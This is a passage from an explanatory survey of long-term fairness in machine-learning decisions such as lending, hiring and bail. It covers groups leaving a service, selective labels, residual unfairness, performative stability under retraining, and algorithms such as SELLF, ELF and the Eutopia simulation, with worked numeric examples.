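base rate in a group = share of the group with costs below reward × (TPR − FPR)

Penn and Patty first equalize the error rates, by randomizing some decisions where necessary, and then set a different reward for each group so that the base rates match. They prove this is always possible without discouraging anyone from becoming qualified.

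In the hiring example, the classifier already has equal error rates, and a wage gain of 1 produces base rates of 0.6 and 0.3. If the wage gain for group b rises to 2, training is worth 1.2 to its members, and 60 percent of them train. Both groups then have a selection rate of 56 percent, a PPV of 0.86 and an NPV of 0.73, so all four criteria hold. But the same job offer is then worth twice as much to a worker in group b.

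Equal compliance requires unequal rewards if, at every cost level, a smaller share of one group has costs below that level. In other cases, the same reward can work for both groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, costs average 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, and vary twice as much in the first. (Someone with a negative cost would comply without any reward.) A large common reward can then lead 84 percent of each group to comply. In another example, the second group's costs average −1. A common reward can then equalize the groups only if it penalizes compliance, which reduces the share who comply to 16 percent in both.

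Penn and Patty present their method to show what is possible and do not recommend it for any particular use. To use it, an institution would need to know how costs are distributed in each group, and people would need to know how the classifier treats them before they choose. An employer would also face a legal obstacle, because paying groups differently for the same work is, according to Coate and Loury, a flagrant violation of equal-employment law. With a public bonus for workers in group b, the employer would not have to pay the groups differently, but the bonus would still depend on group membership.

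Halving group b's training costs would produce the same base rates with equal pay, because its costs would then be spread between 0 and 1, as in group a. Penn and Patty consider this kind of intervention harder, since an institution may be unable to observe or change people's costs.

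## Applicants who leave and outcomes that are never recorded

In the hiring models, selection rules changed how many people trained, but everyone kept applying and employers eventually learned who was qualified. Real applicants can give up on a lender or employer that serves them badly, and a lender has to make a loan to find out whether the applicant would repay it. Past decisions therefore affect who appears in the data, and a fairness check on those data can be wrong about the people who are missing.

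### When a group shrinks

Jin and colleagues give an example in which departures build on themselves. A model makes a single prediction θ for everyone, and the right answer is 1 for each member of group a and 0 for each member of group b. Group a makes up 70 percent of users at the start. The θ with the smallest average squared error is then 0.7, which leaves an error of 0.09 for group a and 0.49 for group b. The group with the larger error loses members:

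group a's new share = 0.70 + 0.1 × (0.49 − 0.09) = 0.74

When the developer retrains, θ moves to 0.74 and the difference in errors grows from 0.40 to 0.48. With each round, the gap between group a's share and 50 percent grows by a factor of 1.2, so the share reaches 79 percent after two rounds and 100 percent after six. The model then predicts 1, which gives no error for group a and the largest possible error for group b.

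If the developer had kept θ at 0.7, group b would still have left, but the errors would have stayed at 0.09 and 0.49. Likewise, a change in group sizes alone can break any of the four fairness criteria only once the developer retrains the classifier, because a larger group counts for more in the average that training minimizes.

Even a frozen classifier can stop meeting a fairness criterion if the applicants who leave differ from those who stay. The table starts with the lender's original 1,000 applicants in group b and assumes that those who stay apply again with the same files. Group a's rates stay the same as in the first row.

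| Who leaves group b | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or a random half | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half of the rejected applicants | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half of the qualified applicants | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

When rejected applicants give up, demographic parity and equalized odds fail. Group b's true positive rate rises because 50 qualified people whom the classifier turned away are no longer counted, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the classifier favors group b. When qualified people leave instead, perhaps because other lenders want them, the change is a label shift, so equalized odds holds while demographic parity and predictive parity fail.

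### When a fair start does not last

Jin and colleagues' model was worse for group b from the beginning. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed that a model can also start out equally accurate for both groups and become unfair through retraining. In their setup,

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

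and the share who stay falls as the group's error rises. They simulated two groups that each gained 1,000 newcomers a round. One classifier served both groups well, but the best classifier for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. Chance differences in accuracy eventually tipped the balance. In most runs, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds.

A fair balance is unstable when reducing one group's error increases the other's by enough and people's decision to stay is sensitive enough to error. Suppose the right answer is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, the groups are equal in size, and the share who stay is e raised to minus the squared error. The best fit is θ = 0, both groups have an error of 1, and 37 percent of each stay. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, retraining moves θ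 toward that group's answer, and the imbalance grows by about 10 percent a round.

Very high turnover would protect the smaller group here. If the formula were steeper, so that at the balance point fewer than about 28 percent of each group stayed, the equal numbers of newcomers would outweigh the effect of retraining.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, added fairness criteria to this kind of model. Their decision maker minimizes total error in each round, subject to demographic parity, equal opportunity or a common cutoff. (They define equal opportunity by false positive rates but say the analysis is essentially the same for true positive rates.) They prove that once one group's share starts to grow, it keeps growing, under these conditions:

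- The groups start in the same proportion as their newcomers, and both are growing.
- Whenever a group's share rises, the next decision rule raises the share of its members who stay and lowers the share of the other group who stay.

The second condition holds if features stay fixed and people leave because of the same errors that training minimizes. The fairness criterion then holds in every round because the decision maker enforces it, but one group still shrinks.

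A group that loses people faster does not vanish while newcomers keep arriving. If each group gains 1,000 people a round, and 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other stay, their sizes settle at 20,000 and 5,000. The groups can diverge faster when qualified and unqualified people leave at different rates, provided the group's features change slowly compared with its size.

In this model, requiring equal error in both groups avoids the problem because error is what makes people leave. Zhang and colleagues suggest that loan and job applicants may instead leave because of rejection. By the same logic, demographic parity would keep the groups' shares steady in that case. A lender would have to know why people leave before choosing a criterion on this basis. The paper has no data on that, so its test on census income records had to assume a formula for departures.

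Hashimoto and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing anyone's group. They train the model to minimize its worst average error across many reweightings of the data, so the people it predicts least accurately count more. This limits the error of every group above a chosen minimum size. In the simulation, the smaller group's accuracy stayed at about 80 percent.

They also had 1,000 crowd workers retype tweets with an autocomplete system, and half of the workers were given tweets in African-American English. The researchers asked the workers whether they would keep using the system and used the answers to simulate how the number of users would change. The remedy raised retention in the African-American English group from 70 to 85 percent. However, the workers only said what they intended to do, and the researchers assigned the dialects instead of recruiting speakers. Hashimoto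 and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans or admissions, because the people it protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Equal rates among past borrowers

Applicants who leave are missing from the data altogether. The lender has a file on each rejected applicant but never learns whether they would have repaid. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for accepted applicants.

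Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 applicants who would repay. The lender previously lent to 80 percent of them in group a and 40 percent in group b. A new model accepts 90 percent of the qualified past borrowers in both groups, so it appears to satisfy equal opportunity. But it accepts a smaller share of the qualified people whom the lender previously turned away.

| Qualified people | Group a | Group b |
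|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 800 | 400 |
| Past borrowers the new model accepts | 720 (90%) | 360 (90%) |
| Previously turned away | 200 | 600 |
| Previously turned away, accepted by the new model | 100 (50%) | 120 (20%) |
| All qualified people the new model accepts | 820 (82%) | 480 (48%) |

The true gap is 34 percentage points, and treating previously rejected people the same in both groups would not close it. If the model accepted half of them in each group, group b's rate would be 66 percent, still 16 points below group a's, because more of group b's qualified people were previously rejected and the model accepts such people less often.

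In this example, nothing changed after deployment. The model satisfied equal opportunity among past borrowers but never among applicants. In the earlier covariate-shift example, the classifier satisfied equal opportunity until the applicants changed. Fresh data on all applicants would help in both cases, but fresh data on borrowers alone would not reveal that the criterion never held among applicants, because the rejected people would still be missing.

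Each round of decisions also determines which outcomes the next model learns from. After deploying the new model, the lender will have repayment records for 820 qualified people in group a and 480 in group b. If it checks the model on those loans, it will find a true positive rate of 100 percent in both groups, because the model accepted everyone in the sample. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal-opportunity gap measured this way is always zero, whatever the real gap. They also show that a zero gap in accuracy or base rates among accepted people guarantees nothing about the gap in the whole population.

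Retraining can make the error worse. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues describe a population in which everyone would repay. A feature is +1 for 10 percent of applicants and −1 for the rest. The model has one coefficient, which cannot be negative. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best coefficient would be zero and it would accept all applicants. If it starts with any positive coefficient, it accepts only the 10 percent. They all repay, so retraining raises the coefficient to the maximum allowed. With a maximum of 4, the model gives everyone else a 2 percent chance of repaying. This happens without any change in the population, but the example relies on a very crude model. A model that could raise its estimate for everyone need not make this mistake.

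### Residual unfairness

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied when a gap like the one in the example appears. They take a classifier with equal true positive rates in the selected data and show that

gap among all applicants = (change in group a's TPR) − (change in group b's TPR)

where each change is from the selected data to the full population. In the example this is (82 − 90) − (48 − 90) = 34 points.

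The gap arises when past decision makers were more lenient toward one group. Suppose a lender approved qualified members of group a even when their scores were mediocre, but approved only the strongest applicants in group b. Group b's borrowers then have much better scores than the full set of qualified applicants in group b. A cutoff that accepts 90 percent of those borrowers will reject many other people in group b who would repay. The adjusted classifier therefore disadvantages the same group that the earlier decisions did.

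There is no such gap if past acceptance depended only on group membership. If the lender had picked a random 80 percent of group a and a random 40 percent of group b, the rejected people in each group would resemble that group's borrowers, and the new model would accept 90 percent of the qualified people in both groups. The lender would have discriminated against group b, but an equal-opportunity check on its records would still be correct.

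Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants and adjusted classifiers to have the same true positive rate across groups of past borrowers. Every classifier with a shared rate between 0.58 and 0.95 disadvantaged the underprivileged group. In practice, it can be hard to guess which group will be disadvantaged. Kallus and Zhou also used real credit card records and hid the outcomes of the 10% of cardholders with the lowest incomes. The adjusted classifiers then disadvantaged younger people over a wide range of cutoffs. When they instead hid the outcomes of the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the classifiers disadvantaged older people.

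Their main case study used records from New York City's stop-and-frisk program, under which police stopped and sometimes searched pedestrians. The model predicted whether a search would find a weapon. Kallus and Zhou adjusted it so that, in the stop records, it would wrongly target 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. They then estimated the rates for the city's population:

| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, stop records | Innocent people wrongly targeted, city population |
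|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

These estimates come from reweighting, which counts each recorded person in proportion to how underrepresented similar people are in the data. If a lender approved 80 percent of applicants with one kind of file and 20 percent with another, each borrower of the first kind would count 1.25 times and each of the second kind 5 times. For the police records, the researchers could correct only for race and precinct. They assumed that, within each race and precinct, residents whom police never stopped had the same other characteristics as those they did stop, including recorded reasons for suspicion. This assumption is strong, so the individual percentages are rough.

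Reweighting also requires ignorability and positivity. Kallus and Zhou note that ignorability can fail if creditworthy applicants are more likely to borrow elsewhere. Positivity fails if a lender never approved a certain kind of applicant.

### An algorithm that fills in missing outcomes

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* treats missing outcomes and changing applicants together. A lender could train a second model to predict which rejected applicants would have repaid and use those predictions in its fairness check, but errors in the second model can hide a gap between groups. Suppose group b has 500 qualified applicants and the lender accepts 240 of them, a true positive rate of 48 percent. If the second model predicts that only 60 of the 260 it rejected are qualified, the lender calculates a rate of 240/300, or 80 percent.

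Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this distortion depends on the group's rejection rate multiplied by the second model's average error among rejected people. The true gap in accuracy or base rates stays below a limit if the calculated gap and the difference between the groups' distortions are each below half that limit. Equal opportunity requires somewhat tighter limits.

Their algorithm, SELLF, applies these conditions while it learns a lending policy by trial and error. The policy gives each applicant a probability of acceptance. SELLF builds on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps, and adds three elements:

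- The outcome model learns from everyone accepted so far. People whom earlier policies were unlikely to accept count for more.
- The algorithm penalizes the policy when the calculated gap exceeds half the limit.
- It also penalizes the policy for rejecting kinds of applicants whom earlier policies rarely accepted, since the outcome model has little evidence about them.

The lending test used the 2003 credit data, grouped scores into ten levels, and included equal numbers of Black and white applicants. Almost half of the Black applicants started in the lowest two levels. Repaying raised a score by one level, defaulting lowered it by one, and rejection left it unchanged. The lender gained 0.2 on a repaid loan and lost 0.8 on a default, the same 4-to-1 ratio as in the earlier lending example. The test limited the equal-opportunity gap to 5 percentage points.

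The comparison included PPO itself, which optimizes only profit, and three methods that can take fairness into account: POCAR, ELBERT and FOCOPS. These three measured the gap among accepted people. Another version of POCAR had access to everyone's true outcome. The profits below exclude the 1,000 units that each lender started with.

| Method | True gap in TPR | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 38 points | 625 |
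| POCAR | 37 points | 627 |
| FOCOPS | 41 points | 627 |
| ELBERT | 30 points | 630 |
| POCAR with all outcomes | 5 points | 157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 246 |
| SELLF with a firm lower cutoff | 5 points | 326 |

The three fairness methods did little or nothing to reduce the actual gap, because the gap they measured was always zero. SELLF reduced the actual gap to 3 points (the paper's text says 5), which was within the limit, without using the missing outcomes. It also earned more than the version of POCAR that had full data, because it accepted more people. But its profit was about 60 percent lower than PPO's. The paper's figures include the starting 1,000, which makes the difference look like 23 percent. The researchers trained each method once and ran the result ten times, so the comparison does not show how much retraining might change the results.

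SELLF did less well on other measures. When the goal was equal base rates, the lending gap fell only from 43 points to 42 under every method, including the one given all outcomes. Lending to people with low scores tended to lower their scores further. In a simulated school admissions program, SELLF reduced the gap in base rates only to 12 points, compared with 15 under PPO. When the goal was equally accurate lending decisions, the gap was 7 points under SELLF and 4 under PPO, probably because SELLF accepted more applicants who went on to default.

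A small gap between groups can also be a bad result. In a simulation of bail decisions, FOCOPS and the version of SELLF with a firm lower cutoff had equal true positive rates because they granted bail to nobody.

### The cost of accepting people at random

SELLF's guarantee requires that everyone it might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. The usual way to arrange this is to randomly accept some people who would otherwise be rejected. For the lender with the 4-to-1 ratio, 100 such loans to people with a repayment probability of 0.4 would cost as much as it earns on 200 repaid loans. About 60 of the borrowers would default and damage their credit, and the lender's estimate of the repayment rate would still have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. SELLF's developers trained it on 500,000 simulated decisions, and they acknowledge that learning by deployment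 may be infeasible when the stakes are high.

Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, discuss further drawbacks of randomized decisions. Two people with identical files can receive different decisions, which may violate anti-discrimination law in some places. Customers may find a lottery unfair, especially an unfamiliar kind. The benefits can also take a long time to appear. In an experiment they cite, randomized policies did not overtake a fixed rule until the fiftieth round. They think exploration may be unjustifiable or illegal in some areas, such as criminal justice, employment and essential financial services.

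Lee and colleagues suggest exploring most where predictions are most uncertain, for example by raising an applicant's chance of a loan when the lender has little data on similar people. Groups with a history of exclusion would often benefit, although the rule would not refer to group membership. In simulations with artificial data, this improved fairness measures without reducing the lender's returns. Loan decisions would still depend partly on chance.

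*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* offers a method for lenders that use a fixed cutoff and accept nobody at random. The lender assumes a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, such as 0.3 to 0.6, and trains the model against the worst case within it. For a standard linear model, the distance between the result of one retraining and the model that complete data would have produced is at most proportional to

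average over all applicants of (width of the range, or 0 if accepted)

The range from 0 to 1 always contains the true probability, but it gives the weakest guarantee. A narrower range gives a stronger guarantee only if the true probability lies inside it. The lender cannot check this without making the loans.

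## Retraining and planning for the changed population

When a population changes, developers usually retrain the model on newer data. Even if a lender does this regularly and imposes its fairness criterion each time, as is often suggested, it fits each model to people who responded to the previous one. In the earlier lending example, two groups' acceptance rates started equal but drifted to 36 and 28 percent after one round of loans. New cutoffs would equalize the rates for those applicants, but the next loans would change the scores again.

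Retraining can keep a classifier fair if it eventually leaves both the model and the population unchanged, because a model that meets the fairness criterion on last round's data will then also meet it in the next round.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues analyze repeated risk minimization, in which the developer deploys a model, collects data from the population it produces, fits the model with the lowest average loss on those data, and repeats.

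In the toy model from the first section, the true probability that Y = 1 is ½ + μX + εθX, so the best fit to the population that θ produces is μ + εθ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a developer who starts at θ = 0.2 retrains to 0.25, then 0.2625, then 0.2656, and approaches 0.2667. The classifier with θ = 0.2667 is performatively stable. It predicts probabilities of 0.767 and 0.233, which match the true probabilities once it is in use.

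Each round here cuts the remaining distance to a quarter. The general result depends on three numbers:

- **ε, the sensitivity of the population.** If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the populations they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The paper measures the difference between populations by how far the data points must move, on average, to turn one into the other.
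- **β, the smoothness of the loss.** It limits how quickly the loss's gradient, which tells training how to adjust the model, can change when the data or the parameters change.
- **γ, the curvature of the loss.** A high γ means that the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from its best fit.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable model from any starting point if ε is below γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining may never converge if any one of these assumptions fails.

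Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose a school gives a tutor to each student whose predicted chance of failing is at least one half. All the students are alike, and they pass with a tutor and fail without one. If the model predicts failure, everyone gets a tutor and passes, so the retrained model predicts success. Nobody then gets a tutor and everyone fails, so the next model predicts failure again. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with this structure.

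Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that such jumps occur whenever people act on a cutoff, as they often do in medicine and education, so the assumption of a weak and smooth response is "patently false in practice". That seems too strong when scores are well spread out, because a small change in the model then moves only a few people across the cutoff. The jumps are a serious problem when many people share a score.

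They propose randomizing between models instead, which can achieve stability however the population responds, provided the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). The school could use a model that predicts a 0.50 chance of failing half the time and one that predicts 0.49 the other half. Half the students would then fail on average, and no single prediction would fit noticeably better. But whether students got a tutor would depend on chance. To find such a mixture, an institution has to deploy a number of models that grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Farina and Perdomo note that even a large social media platform might deploy only a few dozen new models a year. A mortgage lender that waits years for repayment data could deploy far fewer.

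### Stable, best and fair are different things

A stable model is the best fit to the population it produces, but another model might produce a population that is easier to predict. In the toy model, the lowest average squared error after deployment is 0.170, at θ = 0.4, compared with 0.179 for the stable model. The model with θ = 0.4 predicts 0.9 and 0.1 when the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so every prediction is off by 0.1. Its error is still lower because its exaggerated predictions push outcomes toward the extremes, where they are easier to predict. If Y is repayment, people with X = −1 repay 20 percent of the time under this model instead of 23 percent under the stable one, so the model that minimizes the institution's error leaves them worse off.

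Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models and the best models are close together when the population's response is weak and the loss is steeply curved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in general they can be far apart. A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that confirming a model is the best would require comparing it with every other model, each on the population it would produce.

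The definition of stability does not refer to groups. In the earlier version of the toy model with feedback in only one group, the PPVs were 0.75 and 0.70 after the first deployment. If the developer fits each group separately, retraining to stability raises the first to 0.767 and leaves the second unchanged, so the gap in predictive parity grows from 5 percentage points to almost 7. In one of the two earlier examples from Jin and colleagues, retraining settled on a cutoff with 88 percent accuracy in one group and 100 percent in the other. In the other example, retraining drove one group out entirely.

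### Fairness terms that prevent convergence

Jin and colleagues study the effect of adding a fairness term to each round of training. They measure unfairness by how much the groups differ in average loss and in size. Unlike the original version of performative prediction, their framework lets the population depend on its own past as well as on the current model.

One common fairness method penalizes the variance of the groups' losses, with strength ρ. This penalty can be zero whether the groups are treated equally well or equally badly. In an example from Jin and colleagues' paper, two equal groups have losses of (1 + θ)² and (1 − 2θ)², and the penalty is zero both at θ = 0, where each loss is 1, and at θ = 2, where each is 9. With ρ = 0.6, the combined objective is no longer convex, so the convergence theorem does not apply. The paper also reports an experiment in which retraining failed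 to converge.

Their second example concerns distributionally robust optimization, the worst-case reweighting method that Hashimoto and colleagues used to protect shrinking groups. The correct prediction is 1 for group a and −1 for group b, and group a's share of the population is (1 + θ)/2, where θ is the model's parameter. Each retraining favors whichever group did worse last time, so θ alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever.

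However, the weights in this example come from the previous model's errors, while the method's definition requires solving for the weights and the model together. Doing that here gives θ = 0. Both groups then have the same error and the same size, and retraining stops. The example is therefore evidence against using weights that are one round out of date, not against the method itself.

### Fairness terms that allow it

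Jin and colleagues propose three replacements:

- **Group-level penalty.** Add ρ times the average of the groups' squared losses, weighted by group size.
- **Sample-level penalty.** Add ρ times the average squared loss of individuals, which does not require knowing anyone's group.
- **Reweighting.** Multiply each group's share by 1 + ρ × (its loss in the previous round).

Squaring makes large losses count for more, so training gives more weight to the group with the higher loss. Unlike the variance penalty, the group-level penalty never falls when both groups' losses rise. In the variance example, it is ρ at θ = 0 and 81ρ at θ = 2.

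The reweighting also uses last round's losses but responds to them more gently. In the alternating example, when θ = 0.2, group a's share is 0.6 and the losses are 0.64 and 1.44. With ρ = 1, the new weights are in the ratio 0.984 to 0.976, which moves θ to about 0.004.

Retraining with any of these terms converges to a single model if the original problem meets its own convergence conditions and

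ε · (1 + β̃/γ) < 1

where β̃ is a version of β that grows with ρ. For the two penalties,

β̃ = (2ρM + 1) · β + 2ρG²

with M the largest possible loss and G the largest gradient. If β, γ, M and G are all 1, plain retraining needs a sensitivity below 1/3 in this framework. The limit falls to 1/6 with ρ = 1 and to 1/22 with ρ = 5, so the more weight a lender puts on fairness, the less the population may respond if the guarantee is to hold. The model that retraining settles on does not depend on how long the lender waits between rounds.

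Convergence alone does not make that model fair. Jin and colleagues prove that a higher ρ never widens the gap in losses at the stable point, but only for the group-level penalty and for two groups whose sizes change while their members' features and outcomes stay fixed. They also assume that the larger group always has the lower loss, and that a larger gap in losses leads to a larger gap in sizes. A further result doesn't need those last two assumptions. For small ρ, the reduction in the gap is proportional to

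ρ × (group a's share) × (group b's share)

The product of the two groups' shares is 0.25 when the groups are equal in size and 0.0475 when one has shrunk to 5 percent. Other things being equal, the penalty therefore helps least when a group has almost disappeared. None of this guarantees demographic parity or equal opportunity, and it does not cover applicants who change their features.

The experiments gave mixed results. In simulated data, two groups began with 30 and 70 percent of users and could leave if the model served them badly. Without a fairness term, the gap between the groups' losses was above 0.12 after 30 rounds. Strong reweighting reduced it to roughly 0.05, while the penalties left it near 0.1. Another test used real credit records grouped by age, with simulated departures and feature changes. Reweighting and the group-level penalty hardly changed the gap, which stayed at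 about 0.047. The sample-level penalty reduced it to roughly 0.03 but raised the average loss from about 0.625 to 0.65.

### Meeting the criterion without closing the gap

A lender might meet its fairness criterion in every round and still leave a group dependent on that constraint. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) study applicants who respond to last year's cutoff by making real improvements. The decision maker sets a separate cutoff for each group so that acceptance rates are equal. A group counts as disadvantaged if it would have the lower acceptance rate without this constraint.

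Suppose the disadvantaged group's cutoff would be 0.7 without the constraint and is 0.6 with it. Applicants who can improve then aim only for 0.6, so an unconstrained decision maker would still reject them the following year, and the group remains disadvantaged. Xie and Zhang prove that this happens whenever applicants know the cutoff accurately enough. In some populations, the group would overtake the other without the constraint. Xie and Zhang do not show that such populations are typical, so they establish a risk of repeated constraints but not that lenders should avoid these constraints.

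### Learning from earlier models' answers

Retraining also requires outcomes, which are slow to collect. Xie and Zhang consider a college that saves effort by letting its current classifier label most of the new training data. Their illustration starts with four training examples, two of them qualified. Four new applicants then improve enough to be accepted. The classifier labels all four as qualified, but only three are. People label two more applicants, one qualified and one not. The training data now contain seven positive labels out of ten, so the next classifier is more lenient.

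Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises in every round, and that it approaches 100 percent if people label too small a share of the data. Meanwhile, the share of applicants who are qualified can fall, because an easier cutoff gives them less reason to improve. If the human labelers favor one of two identical groups, demographic parity returns only when the college accepts everyone. Labeling each applicant at random according to the estimated probability of being qualified stops the drift but doesn't close the gap between the groups.

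Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed longer chains of classifiers, each trained on its predecessor's labels. They used photographs of faces and images of digits colored to create two artificial groups. Over 40 generations, accuracy on the two digit datasets fell by 10 to 15 percent. On one, the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds each grew by about 20 percentage points. On a dataset of faces balanced by race and gender, accuracy fell from 57 percent to chance level within 10 generations.

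Each classifier appeared almost 100 percent accurate, with no gap in equalized odds, when checked against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones. A lender that fills in missing outcomes with its old model's predictions risks getting the same misleading result.

The researchers also tried drawing training batches in which every combination of group and label was equally common, as far as a resampling budget allowed. This reduced both gaps on three of the four datasets. On one digit dataset, the equalized odds gap started growing again after generation 15 while the demographic parity gap kept shrinking. Mixing in real data slowed the decline. The study didn't include applicants who responded to decisions, so it isolates the effect of bad labels but provides little evidence of how fast a lender's records would deteriorate.

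The usual measures of quality may not show that a model is becoming less fair. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that demographic disparities grew when language models were repeatedly trained on their own text, even as the models got better at predicting text.

### Testing a model against recorded long-term outcomes

A lender can set a requirement for what happens to people later instead of equalizing a statistic in each round. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces an algorithm for this called ELF. It needs past records of each person's features, group, outcome and prediction, along with a delayed result, such as their savings rate two years after the decision. It also needs the probability that the old model would make each prediction.

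ELF estimates what would have happened under a new model by reweighting these records:

estimated result = recorded result × (new model's chance of that prediction) / (old model's chance of it)

If the old model approved 50 percent of a certain kind of applicant and the new one would approve 80 percent, each approved applicant's result gets a weight of 1.6 (80/50) and each rejected applicant's gets a weight of 0.4 (20/50).

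ELF uses part of the data to choose a candidate model and the rest to test it. A lender might require that a group's average result be no worse than under the old model. ELF calculates a confidence bound and returns the candidate only if the bound meets the requirement. Suppose the required savings rate is 10 percent, the estimate under the candidate is 10.5 percent, and the standard deviation is 10 points. With 2,500 people in the test, the lower 90 percent bound is about 10.2 percent, so the candidate passes. With 100 people, the bound is about 9.2 percent, and ELF returns "No Solution Found".

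The user sets the maximum chance, such as 10 percent, that ELF returns a model that violates the requirement. If a suitable model exists, ELF will find one given enough data. When ELF finds none, the lender has to keep its old model, collect more data or relax the requirement. Finding no model counts as fair under the guarantee, although the old model may be treating a group badly.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States. The classifier predicted whether they would have a full-time job, and it had to leave neither Black nor White youth worse off in the long run than the old model did. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke this requirement. Methods that enforced demographic parity, equal opportunity and similar criteria always broke it for Black youth. With 1,000 training examples, ELF was 83 percent accurate and the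 other methods were over 90 percent. With about 4,100 examples, ELF returned a model 91 percent of the time.

This test was easier than it sounds because the researchers generated the long-term results with a formula in which every positive prediction improved a person's result by the same amount. To meet the requirement, the new model only had to predict employment at least as often for each race as the old model had. The test confirms that the statistical guarantee works, but it does not show that the algorithm can find policies that improve real lives.

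The guarantee also has conditions that lenders may not meet. Like other reweighting methods, ELF needs positivity, so it cannot evaluate loans to people whom a fixed cutoff always rejected. Weber and colleagues note that many models assign some probability to every label, but that helps only if the lender drew its decisions at random from those probabilities. They also require that the world not have changed since the data were collected, which they acknowledge is less plausible after a longer delay. The method accounts for a loan's effect on the person who receives it, but not for new applicants who respond to the new model.

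### Planning over many rounds

Reinforcement learning can account for those later applicants. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes one common formulation, in which the lender maximizes its total reward over many rounds while keeping a running total of fairness within a limit, without knowing in advance how the population will respond. Other versions give later rounds less weight. Valdrighi and colleagues observe that all the earlier methods they reviewed assume outcomes are available during learning.

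The repeated-lending simulation by Palit and colleagues is called Eutopia. Its lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and it learns in these steps:

1. **Observe.** A group of applicants arrives. The lender sees their wealth, loan size, gender, repayment history and other features.
2. **Decide.** Its policy gives each applicant a probability of approval, and the lender draws its decisions from these.
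3. **Collect.** The lender earns interest on each repaid loan and loses the amount lent on each default.
4. **Let the population respond.** Borrowers who repay become wealthier. People apply more often when their group is wealthier or has had more loans approved recently.
5. **Adjust the policy.** After 200 rounds of decisions, the lender changes its policy to increase its average profit minus γ times a fairness gap.
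6. **Adjust the weight on fairness.** The multiplier γ (unrelated to the curvature above) rises while the fairness constraint is violated and falls once the policy meets it.

A standard learner treats the population's response as outside its control. Palit and colleagues compared this kind of learner with a performative learner, which accounts for how a change in policy will change who applies. The standard learner usually ended up approving almost everyone. When both learners optimized only for profit, the performative one earned about seven times as much.

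### Which aims closed the wealth gap

The simulation had 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on US census data, in which men were better off. The researchers tried two fairness measures, wealth and the true positive rate. For each measure, they penalized the gap between the groups, rewarded the level of the worse-off group, or rewarded the two groups' total. The table gives averages for the performative learner over ten runs.

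| What the lender pursued besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Smaller gap in wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Higher wealth in the worse-off group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
| Higher total wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |
| Smaller gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Higher true positive rate in the worse-off group | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
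| Higher total of true positive rates | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 |

Only penalizing the wealth gap reliably closed it. The other two wealth aims reversed the gap, so women finished well ahead. This is unsurprising when the aim is total wealth, since the total does not depend on who holds the money. It is harder to understand when the aim is the wealth of the worse-off group. Palit and colleagues point out that this aim gives the lender a signal only from the poorer group, but that does not explain why the lender did not switch to helping men once they had become poorer.

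The average gap of 208 in the table is a poor guide to what a lender would get from a single attempt. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 1,329, which is too large for ten positive gaps with that average. Some runs must have ended with men far ahead and others with women far ahead.

Penalizing the gap in true positive rates had almost no long-run effect, because γ fell to its minimum once the lender had met the equal opportunity criterion. Men were wealthier and eventually filed four times as many applications as women. The share of women who received a loan peaked at 5 to 7 percent per 200-round episode and then fell to 1.8 percent, although equal opportunity still held among the women who continued to apply. Under the three aims based on true positive rates, 15 to 26 percent of each group never received a loan, but the lender served nearly everyone when it was penalized for the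 wealth gap.

Eutopia leaves out the harm that a default does to the borrower and keeps each person's loan size and chance of default fixed. The researchers also chose how strongly approvals encourage applications. Palit and colleagues present the simulator as a way to compare methods, not as a general recipe. The results support the narrower conclusion that a lender can satisfy equal opportunity throughout while the wealth gap between groups grows.

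### Whether a lender can know enough to plan

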